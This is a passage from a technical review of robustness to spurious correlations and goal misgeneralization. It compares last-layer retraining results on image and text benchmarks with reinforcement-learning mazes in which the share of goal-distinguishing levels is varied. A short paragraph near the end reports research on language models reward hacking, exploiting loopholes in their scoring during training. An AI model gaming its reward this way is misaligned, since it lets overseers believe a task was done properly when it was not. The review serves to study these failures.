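A newer method uses a small labelled set to set the weights themselves. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, train a network with ERM on part of the unlabelled data, then repeatedly retrain its last layer on another part while adjusting the weight of each example. To decide which weights to raise, they estimate how a small increase would change the loss on each labelled group:

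change in group loss ≈ −(gradient of group loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of example's loss)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. A negative result means that giving the example more weight should help the group. Computing H⁻¹ takes far too much computation for a whole network but is practical for one layer. With weight decay, a single layer also has a unique best solution that depends on the example weights, so their effect does not fade as it can in a large network. Qiao and colleagues report an average gain of 1.0 point over the best earlier method that used the same number of group labels, which is small compared with the differences that tuning alone can make.

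### A larger share of the same examples

On Waterbirds, raising the effective minority fraction gives much of the benefit of collecting more minority images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on data with a real 50% minority, about 2,400 images, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%. Subsampling reached 89.1% with 112 minority images, and group DRO reached 91.4% with 240. The training recipes differ, so the remaining gaps are not precise, but the low share of minority images seems to have limited ERM more than their low number did. However, these networks were pretrained, and pretrained networks need fewer examples.

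None of these methods adds variety to the minority group. Giving a photograph a weight of 62 has the same effect on the average loss as adding 61 copies of it, and the copies contain no new species, poses or forests. In three passes of group-balanced sampling on Waterbirds, a network trains on each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 64 times. It can memorise those photographs without learning to recognise other waterbirds in forests, which would explain the 15.4-point gap between training and test accuracy under group DRO. Reweighting cannot help if the training set has no waterbirds on land, and if it has only one, that photograph gets a quarter of the total weight and a large network could memorise it.

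## Retraining the last layer on a small balanced set

A network is less able to memorize a few heavily weighted photographs when only part of it is retrained. Kirichenko and colleagues propose deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a network with ERM, then replaces only its last layer, fitting the new one to data in which all groups are the same size. They argue that this is enough because ERM networks learn the core feature but give it too little weight in the final prediction.

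### The procedure

The main part of a ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature z by a weight w and adds up the results:

logit = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈z₂₀₄₈ + b

If some features respond to birds and others to backgrounds, new weights can make the bird outweigh the background. DFR finds these weights in five steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training set. This requires no group labels.
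2. Discard the last layer, run held-out images through the rest of the network and save their features.
3. Keep every held-out image from the smallest group, and randomly pick the same number from each of the other groups.
4. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the features.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random picks, and average the ten sets of weights.

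The held-out images come from the validation set, which has group labels. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list 133 validation images in each of the two waterbird groups, so each balanced subset has 532 images. With 2,048 features and only about 500 examples, a logistic regression can fit the data perfectly in many ways. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore add an L1 penalty:

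objective = (total loss on the balanced subset) + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₂₀₄₈|)

The penalty increases by the same amount for each unit of weight, however small the weight already is, so a feature that hardly reduces the loss gets a weight of exactly zero. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) replicated the method in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that about 65% of the weights were zero on Waterbirds. The strength of the penalty, λ, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues choose it by fitting on half of the validation set and testing on the other half, then refit on the whole set.

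Removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging three regressions instead of using one raised it from about 85% to 88.6% on CelebA. Retraining the last two layers worked about as well as retraining only the last one, but retraining every layer from scratch on the balanced images gave only 35.6% on Waterbirds.

Kirichenko and colleagues also stress cutting the groups to equal size. When they instead kept all the CelebA validation images and sampled the groups equally often, worst-group accuracy was only 67.7%. But LaBonte and colleagues got 87.0% with equal sampling, so other differences in training probably explain most of that drop.

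### Results on the benchmarks

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ERM → DFR | Average accuracy, ERM → DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

DFR roughly matches group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA while needing group labels only for the validation set, but it falls three points short on MultiNLI. Its accuracy also depends much less on the training recipe than ERM's does. Over eight recipes on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, but after retraining the last layer it ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%. The run that scored 24.1% had therefore learned features almost as useful as those of the others.

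These comparisons give DFR an advantage because the validation set supplies extra minority images. The Waterbirds validation set has 599, compared with 240 in the training set. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced subsets from the training set instead, worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on Waterbirds but fell to 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments.

On the five-class Colored MNIST data, DFR makes the dose-response curve much flatter.

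| Correlation strength | Worst-group accuracy after DFR | Gain over ERM, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 93.8% | 8.7 |
| 0.9 | 92.6% | 26.6 |
| 0.95 | 91.6% | 50.8 |
| 0.995 | 80.4% | 80.4 |
| 1.0 | 77.3% | 77.3 |

At the two strongest correlations, ERM scored zero. But the retraining data for this experiment came from about 6,000 held-out digits with random colours, of which about 4,800 were counterexamples, more than the 2,700 in the training set at a correlation strength of 0.95. The accuracy after retraining also falls by 16 points between 0.8 and 1.0, so a strong correlation makes the features worse and also gives colour too much weight.

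### Features learned without minority examples

Kirichenko and colleagues' most striking evidence comes from networks they trained without minority examples. They used minority examples, taken from the training set, only to retrain the last layer. The table compares these networks with networks trained on all groups and retrained in the same way.

| Dataset | Trained without minority groups, before retraining | Trained without minority groups, after retraining | Trained on all groups, after retraining |
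|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9% | 89.9% | 90.2% |
| CelebA | 21.7% | 89.0% | 80.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 73.0% | 71.5% |
| CivilComments | 8.4% | 66.5% | 58.0% |

On three of the four datasets, the networks did better after retraining if the first stage of training had left out the minority examples. Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation is that a network produces different features for a minority image it has trained on than for a new image of the same kind, so the new last layer learns from unrepresentative examples. This fits the evidence that networks partly memorize their minority images. It also means that scarce counterexamples may help more if researchers save them for retraining the last layer.

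In a control experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to the balanced validation images without first training the network on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.7%, about one point below the 89.9% in the table. The pretrained network could already distinguish the birds well enough, so the 89.9% is weak evidence of what ERM learns from data with a perfect spurious correlation.

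On CelebA, the same control reached only 73.1%, so training on CelebA clearly improved the features. Even a network trained on CelebA from random weights reached 85.0% after its last layer was retrained. However, removing blond men does not make gender a perfect predictor of hair colour. More than half of the remaining images show women, some blond and some not, and the network has to learn hair colour to tell them apart. The CelebA result therefore shows that a network can apply to men what it learned from women, which is a weaker claim than saying that it can learn a core feature that training never required.

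CivilComments is a better test of the stronger claim because every training comment in the reduced dataset could be classified by whether it mentioned an identity. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy on it from 8.4% to 66.5%. Kirichenko and colleagues did not report how well an untuned BERT would do with a new last layer, so some of that gain may also come from pretraining.

### When the core feature is missing

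Kirichenko and colleagues ran a control of this kind without pretraining, using the Dominoes images, which show an easy digit above a harder picture. They trained a network on the top digits alone, then retrained its last layer on balanced images with both halves. The first stage gave the network no information about the bottom half, yet it reached 92.5% accuracy when the bottom half was a 7 or a 9, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks. Features learned for one task can therefore support high accuracy on another. Anyone claiming that a trained agent already represents the intended goal would need a similar control.

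At correlation strengths of 95% and 99%, networks trained on the full images beat the control on all three datasets, good evidence that they had learned the core feature. At 100%, they beat it only on the digits, scoring 99% against about 92%. On cars and trucks they did about as well as the control, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When the spurious feature predicted every label and the core feature was much harder, the network seems to have learned almost nothing useful about the core feature, and no choice of last-layer weights could make up for that.

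Small datasets can have the same effect. On Waterbirds without pretraining, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to 53.9%, and average accuracy was only 62.6%.

Retraining the last layer also had a limited effect on ImageNet networks, which tend to classify objects by texture instead of shape. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network on such images, which raised it to 81.4%. In another ImageNet test, with objects on mismatched backgrounds, retraining the last layer reduced the share of images classified by background only from 14.8% to 11.2%.

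### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Le and colleagues tested DFR on telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in medical photographs. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch on the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group, the researchers pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
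| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM, and report that retraining raised its accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%. But after retraining, benign lesions without a patch had the lowest accuracy, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined, the lowest accuracy of any group, rose only to 77.7%.

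The patches may not have caused the low accuracy on malignant lesions. The ERM network classified these lesions equally well with and without a patch, but if it had treated patches as a sign of benign lesions, it should have done worse when they were present. The cause could instead be that only 12% of the training images were malignant. Retraining on equal classes would then make the network more likely to predict "malignant", which would also explain the 17-point drop in accuracy on benign lesions without a patch.

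After retraining, a patch raised accuracy in both classes, by 13 points for malignant lesions and 18 for benign ones. This may be because the pasted patches looked different from the real ones and gave the new last layer another spurious feature to use. Balancing the groups does not prevent this, because they are defined only by whether a patch is present.

Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image activated individual neurons. Some neurons responded mainly to patches, and DFR gave these a weight of zero. Others responded only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one, and DFR kept some of these. A new last layer can change the weight on such a neuron, but it cannot separate the two responses. Le and colleagues caution that activation maps can be inaccurate and that their results may not apply to other datasets.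 Still, one would expect to find mixed neurons where a network's logits are less additive than they are on Waterbirds.

### Whether group DRO learns better features

If ERM already learns good features, methods such as group DRO may mainly improve how the last layer combines them. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained networks with ERM and with several methods that give more weight to rare groups or classes, then applied DFR to all of them. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 68.8% before retraining and 91.1% after, while group DRO scored 90.6% before and 90.0% after. Across six datasets, including satellite photographs and chest X-rays, no method improved on ERM by more than one or two points after retraining.

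The choice of network and pretraining made a larger difference. With ConvNeXt, a newer image network, ERM followed by DFR reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues also found that networks with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. Better general features seem to help more than training methods designed for spurious correlations, if a balanced set is available for retraining.

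### How many counterexamples are needed afterwards

DFR changes the practical question from how many counterexamples a network needs during training to how many it needs afterwards. On Waterbirds, the network trained without counterexamples reached 89.9% after its last layer was retrained with at most 240 of them. LaBonte and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the number used for retraining. On CelebA, they started with 92 images from each group, then replaced some of the blond men with blond women. When they kept a quarter of the blond men, the set had 23 blond men and 161 blond women.

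On average over the four benchmarks, the first quarter of the worst-group examples gave 67% of the total improvement over ERM. Returns diminish, as they do for whole networks, but the 67% figure overstates the effect of the first few counterexamples because the classes were the same size throughout, and balancing the classes helps by itself. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained on half of the CelebA validation set, worst-group accuracy was 41.9% with no balancing, 73.7% with equal classes and 87.0% with equal groups. On Waterbirds, results were erratic when the set had fewer than ten images from the worst groups.

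LaBonte and colleagues also trained a network on 95% of the training data and retrained its last layer on the other 5%, balancing only the classes. They called the result a "free lunch" because this beat class-balanced ERM trained on all the data, by up to 17 points, on every benchmark except MultiNLI. Minority examples were as scarce in the 5% as in the 95%.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason. They first suspected that ERM makes the features of all training images in a class collapse towards the class average, which majority images dominate, but they found no such collapse within the usual length of training. They then varied the minority fraction from about 5% to 50% in both the training set and the held-out set. Retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out set had the larger minority fraction.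 The free lunch came largely from a weak baseline, because the class balancing that LaBonte and colleagues had used with ERM works poorly on CelebA and CivilComments.

Retraining the last layer gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training a whole network with ERM at the same minority fraction. The two sets of scores correlated above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The last layer therefore seems to need about the same share of counterexamples as a whole network but far fewer in total, because the held-out set is much smaller. For Waterbirds, Hill and colleagues held out a fifth of the training data.

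Someone still has to find those counterexamples. Automatic feature reweighting, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with the ERM network's own predictions. According to Hill and colleagues, it weights each held-out example in proportion to

(1 / number of held-out examples in its class) × exp(−γ × p)

where p is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct label. If γ is 5, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 55 times the weight of one with p = 0.9 in the same class. Because the network has not trained on these examples, it cannot have memorized them, so its mistakes should be a better guide to the minority than mistakes on training data. With γ = 0, the method only balances the classes.

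LaBonte and colleagues instead pick the held-out examples whose predictions differ most between the final network and an earlier version of it, then ask for labels on only those, which can take as few as 20 labels. Worst-group accuracy was 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, though they still used group labels to choose the settings. Picking examples at random gave 91.1% and 80.2%, so picking them by disagreement added only two to four points.

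Other researchers have focused on the linear classifier. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how best to weight the loss when retraining the last layer. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) concerns whitening, which rescales features and removes the correlations between them. Neither approach can recover a core feature that the network never learned.

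## Reinforcement learning with a few levels that separate goal from proxy

Many training games use a program to generate their levels, so an experimenter can set the share of levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy, just as one can set the share of waterbirds pictured on land in a supervised dataset. Two teams have done this, and the second produced something close to a dose-response curve.

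### Random coins and wandering cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin appeared at a random place instead of at the end of the level. They then tested the agents on levels with randomly placed coins. When 2% of the training levels had random coins, agents were much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end, and larger shares helped further. If this experiment used the paper's standard training set of 100,000 levels, 2% was 2,000 levels. Langosco and colleagues claimed only a great improvement at 2%, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that this share "prevents" goal misgeneralization. The original paper has no results for shares between 0% and 2%.

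An agent that runs to the end of a level sometimes hits the coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. An agent that ignored the coin would miss visible and invisible coins equally often. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed visible coins slightly less often than invisible ones, so the coin had some influence on them. The researchers separately counted how often agents died or got stuck.

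To test whether the agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The agent's policy and its critic had therefore learned different proxies in the same training run.

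In a second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained new agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, using larger and larger regions. Agents found randomly placed cheese more often as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

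This response appears far weaker than the one in CoinRun, but the share of levels that distinguish the goal from a proxy depends on the proxy. If the region is five squares by five and every square is equally likely, the cheese lies outside the corner square in 96% of levels, so almost every level separates "get the cheese" from "go to the corner square". But an agent can do well on all of these levels by going to the corner and looking for the cheese once it is nearby. Hardly any level separates the goal from this second proxy, "go to that part of the maze, then get the cheese", so an agent can switch to it and still fit the training levels.

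### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simpler versions of such games on a 13-by-13 grid, where they could generate new levels throughout training.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
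| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the third game, opening a chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce, collecting every key is nearly the best way to open chests. When there are ten keys and three chests, collecting every key wastes time, which lowers the return because later rewards count for less.

The share of distinguishing levels, α, ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with extra runs at 0% and 100%. The standard method, domain randomization, drew new levels from the same fixed mixture throughout training. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization for 200 million steps in the two cheese games and 400 million in keys and chests. The test measured average return on 256 distinguishing levels.

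In the corner game and in keys and chests, agents misgeneralized until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. The table also lists the number of distinguishing levels in training, assuming that each of the 256 copies of the game running in parallel got a new level after every 128 steps. For keys and chests, the numbers would be twice as large.

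| Share α | Distinguishing levels in 200 million steps | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 156,000 | Mostly cheese | Mostly cheese |
| 1% | about 15,600 | Corner | Mostly cheese |
| 0.1% | about 1,560 | Corner | Dish |
| 0.01% | about 156 | Corner | Dish |
| 0.001% | about 16 | Corner | Dish |

The entries simplify a gradual change. For the corner game, the researchers also tested one agent per training condition on 122 copies of a maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with higher α reached the cheese in more of these positions, but there were still some where they failed. An agent can therefore have a fairly good average return even though it never reaches the cheese in some positions.

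The generator also makes some mazes in which walls block every path to the cheese. In the corner game, this happens in about 7% of the levels meant to be distinguishing, so the effective share of distinguishing levels is slightly below α and no agent could get the full return. The score of the agents trained only on distinguishing levels is a better estimate of the highest achievable score.

### Checking that the agents were competent

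A low return on distinguishing levels could mean that the agent could not find its way through the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ruled this out in two ways. First, they tested the agents on ordinary levels, where those in both cheese games earned high returns at every value of α. The agents in keys and chests did too, except those that had trained only on distinguishing levels and had never encountered a maze with few keys.

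Second, they scored the agents on the distinguishing levels as if the proxy were the real goal, giving a point for reaching the corner or the dish. No agent had trained on this score. It was high where the true return was low and fell as the true return rose, as one would expect from agents that could still navigate but were heading for the wrong place.

The evidence is weaker for keys and chests, where a proxy score is hard to define. The researchers instead counted the keys that the agent was carrying. There are at most three chests to open, so an agent carrying more than three keys has probably collected some it doesn't need. But in many distinguishing levels, keys lie on the way to the chests, so the agent can pick them up without a detour.

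### More training and more conspicuous dishes

In the dish game, longer training helped a little. At a share of 0.1%, agents still went for the dish after 200 million steps but gradually stopped as training continued to 1,500 million. At lower shares, the extra training had little effect.

These results may depend on the number of distinguishing levels as much as on their share. By the same calculation as in the table, 1,500 million steps at 0.1% include about 11,700 distinguishing levels, close to the 15,600 that were enough at 1%. At 0.01%, the longer run includes only about 1,170, fewer than the 1,560 that were too few at 0.1% after 200 million steps. A threshold in the number of levels fits all four outcomes, but a fixed threshold in the share does not, because 0.1% was too low after 200 million steps and high enough after 1,500 million. However, these results come from one game with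 three runs per condition, and longer training also adds ordinary levels.

The pattern also resembles LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model of a classifier, which learns the core feature later when the minority fraction is lower, but still learns it. In that model, lowering the fraction from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the time needed by about seven. The dish game took at most 200 million steps at 1% and between 200 and 1,500 million at 0.1%, which is consistent with a factor of seven but also with much smaller or larger factors.

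The 1% threshold in the dish game depends on how the dish is shown to the agent. The agent receives each level as a stack of grids marking the positions of the walls, mouse, cheese and dish. The cheese has one grid and the dish has six identical ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the copies to make the dish easier to learn, since cheese and dish would otherwise be interchangeable. With only one dish grid, agents were fairly robust even when a small share of levels separated the cheese from the dish, and extra grids made agents much more likely to go for the dish. Text classifiers also tended to need a larger share of counterexamples when the spurious feature was easier to extract.

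### When a proxy is nearly optimal

Why would ordinary training leave an agent with the wrong goal when some levels punish it? Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a simple reason in their Theorem 1. They scale rewards so that the return on any level lies between 0 and 1, and call a policy near-optimal if its average training return is within ε of the best possible. The tolerance ε stands for the fact that real training stops before reaching the optimum. The theorem says:

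if α ≤ ε, some near-optimal policy pursues the proxy goal on every level

The proof constructs such a policy. On ordinary levels, pursuing the proxy also earns the best possible return, so the policy loses nothing. On distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, and these make up a share α of training. Its average loss is therefore

average loss ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε

If a share β of the test levels are distinguishing, the same policy falls more than β × C short of the best return on the test levels, where C is the minimum regret in the definition of a distinguishing level. Suppose α is 1%, ε is 2%, C is 0.5 and every test level is distinguishing. The policy then falls at most 0.01 short of the best return in training but more than 0.5 short in testing.

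If no levels distinguish the goal from the proxy, even perfect training leaves the goal undetermined. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related lemma about two goals that have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge sharply in some new one. If a training process may return any capable agent that is optimal in training, it can return one that pursues the wrong goal in the new situation.

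The classifier counterpart of Theorem 1 holds because a rule that uses only the spurious feature has an average accuracy of 1 − m. If a perfect classifier exists and training accepts any classifier whose average accuracy is within ε of perfect, the spurious rule is acceptable whenever m ≤ ε. On Waterbirds, where m is 5%, any training procedure that accepts 95% accuracy could therefore produce a network that uses only the background.

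The same arithmetic gives a limit in the other direction. Ordinary levels cannot make up for losses on distinguishing ones, since regret is never negative. Hence, for any near-optimal policy,

average regret on distinguishing levels ≤ ε / α

and, for any classifier,

average error on minority examples ≤ average error / m

With a tolerance of 2%, the average regret on distinguishing levels can be as high as 1 when α is 2%, but at most 0.2 when α is 10%. The Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained for a single pass had an average error of 6.2%, which is more than the minority fraction, so it could have failed on every minority example. It came close to failing completely on its worst group.

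The two cases are less alike when the classifier is judged by the loss it minimizes instead of its accuracy. The usual logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so being confidently wrong on 5% of examples can greatly increase the average loss. A classifier that follows the spurious rule gets its lowest average loss, about 0.20, by giving its predictions a probability of 95%. At a minority fraction of 1%, the lowest average loss is 0.056. The tolerance would have to be four to six times as large as m for the spurious rule to pass, whereas an agent that pursues the proxy loses at most α.

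The same problem occurs in language models trained on small datasets. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning sets in which the intended rule and a spurious one give nearly equal loss because the examples include too few exceptions. It proposes adding a plain-language description of the task as a second training signal, which can favour the intended rule without adding counterexamples.

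### What training actually finds

Theorem 1 and its classifier counterpart show only that a bad solution would score well enough, not which solution training will reach. At a share of 0.1%, the theorem applies equally to a dish with one grid and a dish with six, yet the agents behaved differently. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they characterize the possibility of misgeneralization and do not model which solutions the network or training method tends toward. The theorem is also hard to use for forecasting because nobody knows the value of ε for a given training run.

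The preferences can differ even between similar games. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. In both cases, the training levels had given the agents no reason to prefer either feature.

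Brown and Young trained 108 agents in this way, most in two stages with a different goal object in each. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and gave each object a score for how strongly the agent preferred it. In about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents thus had fairly consistent preferences between objects they had never had to choose between in training.

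These preferences depended on the order of training. An agent that had learned to value a feature in the first stage still valued it after the second, even when the second goal object lacked it. When the two goal objects shared a feature, the agent relied on that feature more and learned less about the new one. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which learning an easy feature slows the learning of others. If the same holds for distinguishing levels, a share of them that is large enough from the start of training may be too small if they are added only after the agent has learned the proxy. Brown and Young did not test this. In some stages they added a second, unrewarded object, which could separate colour from shape, but they put it in either all of a stage's levels or none.

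### Language-model agents

There appear to be no comparable curves for agents built on large language models. The closest experiment is probably Cruz and colleagues' work with film reviews, but it used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a task that resembled classification.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in grid worlds with a goal given in the prompt. The agent always succeeded when it needed a key to unlock a door on its way. However, goal-like objects that had no function also systematically influenced it, perhaps because its training text often links keys with progress in games. These objects resemble the extra keys in keys and chests, but nobody controlled how often keys were useful in the training text, so the result does not show how the agent's behavior varies with that frequency.

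*SimHack* (2026) comes closer to varying the training mixture. It studies reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole in its scoring, during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Some training prompts contributed far more to hacking than others, and choosing a different curriculum delayed it. Hacking did not necessarily take off earlier when its initial rate was higher. The share of problematic examples may therefore matter less than which examples they are. Similarly, different selections of Waterbirds images with the same group sizes gave different results. However, prompts with loopholes reward the wrong behaviour, so adding more of them should make hacking worse. Adding distinguishing levels should have the opposite effect, because they reward the agent only for the right behaviour.

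### Agents and classifiers side by side

The next table sets the reinforcement learning results beside some of the supervised ones. Arrows show what changed as the share rose.

| Set-up | Share of distinguishing levels or counterexamples | Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 0% → 2% | Usually misses the coin → misses it much less often | How often the agent reaches the end without the coin |
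| Cheese in the corner; keys and chests | 1% → 10% | Mostly proxy → mostly intended goal | Average return on distinguishing levels |
| Cheese on a dish, six dish grids | 0.1% → 1% | Mostly proxy → mostly intended goal | Average return on distinguishing levels |
| Waterbirds, pretrained network | 0% → 5% → 50% | 38.4% → 73.8% → 91.9% | Accuracy on the worst of 4 groups |
| Five-class Colored MNIST, no pretraining | 0.5% → 5% → 20% | 0.0% → 40.8% → 85.1% | Accuracy on the worst of 25 groups |
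| Ten-class Colored MNIST, ordinary training | 0.5% → 5% → 20% | 43.7% → 85.5% → 94.9% | Average accuracy with random colours |
| BERT on HANS, 1,000 examples added | 0.07% → 0.19% | 4.8% → 94.4% | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs |

Whether agents appear to need about as many exceptions as classifiers or 50 times as many depends on which classifier in this table they are compared with, and on what the percentages are a share of. The corner game and five-class Colored MNIST both show near-total failure at around 1% or below and large gains by 10%. BERT needed counterexamples in only 0.19% of all MultiNLI training pairs, but these were 22% of the pairs with complete word overlap.

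It is also unclear what counts as a threshold. The reinforcement learning papers describe the share at which misgeneralization largely stops, while the supervised ones mostly report accuracy at each share, so comparing them requires deciding what score counts as success. On five-class Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy reaches half of its value without a correlation at a share between 5% and 10%, but reaches 90% of that value only at about 20%, and either share could be called the threshold. The formal definition of goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues does not settle the matter because, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, it does not specify what counts as a low reward.

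Following the proxy also affects the scores differently. A classifier that relies entirely on the background gets 0% on the minority groups, but an agent that ignores the coin still collects it now and then, and one that gathers too many keys still opens chests. Worst-group accuracy is also a minimum across groups, whereas the return in the grid worlds is an average over all positions of the cheese. The ten-class Colored MNIST results are closer to the grid-world returns because they are averages too. The Colored MNIST network got 43.7% right with 0.5% counterexamples, while agents in the corner game still misgeneralized with 1%.

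Even that comparison is between an easy recognition task and a game that requires navigation, and a labelled example may also differ from an episode in ways that matter. A cleaner test would use the same mazes for supervised and reinforcement learning. One could train a classifier with the same network as the agent to predict the first step of the shortest path to the cheese from the corner game's grids, and vary the share of mazes with the cheese outside the corner.

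## How a distinguishing episode differs from a minority example

A minority example, such as a photograph of a waterbird on land, comes with its correct label, but a distinguishing episode, such as a maze with the cheese away from the corner, offers only a reward that the agent may not find. This and other differences should shift the dose-response curve, though not all in the same direction. Few experiments isolate any of these differences, so the case for each rests mostly on argument.

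### Labels and attempts

A label gives the right answer whatever the classifier predicted, while a reward only scores what the agent did. If the mouse walks to the corner and the cheese is elsewhere, it gets a reward of zero, which doesn't indicate where the cheese was.

Suppose an agent trains on 10,000 episodes, of which 1% are distinguishing, and the proxy it follows leads it to the true goal by accident in a tenth of those. A classifier with the same proportions would have 100 labelled counterexamples, but the agent has only ten episodes in which reaching the true goal earned a reward. With N episodes, a share α of distinguishing levels and an accidental success rate h,

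episodes with positive evidence = N × α × h

α would have to be 10% to get 100 such episodes out of 10,000. If only positive evidence counted, agents would need a share 1/h times the share classifiers need.

Agents do sometimes succeed by accident. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment, training an agent with the coin at the end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it was evidently getting those coins by running into them. The rate h will differ between games, and it should fall as the policy becomes less random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave agents a small bonus for keeping their actions varied, and this bonus was ten times larger in keys and chests than in the two cheese games.

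The 90 failed episodes can still teach the agent something, because the training algorithm also fits a value estimate. The critic predicts the return from each state, and in simplified form the policy learns from the difference:

advantage = return − predicted return

A positive advantage makes the episode's actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. In the example, suppose a success returns 1, a failure returns 0, and the agent always succeeds on ordinary levels.

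| Critic | Prediction on distinguishing levels | Advantage of an accidental success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell the levels apart | 0.991 | +0.009 | −0.991 |
| Recognises distinguishing levels | 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 |

At first, each failure pushes the policy strongly away from its usual route, while an accidental success barely changes it. Once the critic predicts failure on distinguishing levels, successes change the policy more. Subtracting the critic's prediction does not change the average direction of the updates over many episodes, so the critic adds no evidence about where the cheese is. But without that subtraction, an episode with zero return would have no effect on the policy.

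Even a strong push away from the corner is less informative than a label. Ruling out "landbird" in a two-class problem leaves only "waterbird", but a mouse with four possible moves per step has about a trillion possible sequences of 20 moves, and ruling out one leaves nearly all of them.

If the agent never succeeds, the critic learns to predict zero, the advantage becomes zero and the agent learns nothing from the level. Something close to this happened when Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on whichever levels gave the lowest return. In the corner game, about 80% of the selected levels were mazes with no path to the cheese, and the agents did not even learn to solve ordinary levels. They suggest that the agents mostly failed because they never received any reward. Group DRO also concentrates on the cases where a model does worst, but every hard example still has a label. This comparison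 somewhat overstates the agents' disadvantage, since many of these mazes were impossible rather than hard.

### Data that change with the policy

Waterbirds has the same 240 minority images throughout training. In reinforcement learning, Langosco and colleagues note, each policy update also shifts the distribution of training data. The share of distinguishing levels can therefore differ from the share of experience that comes from them.

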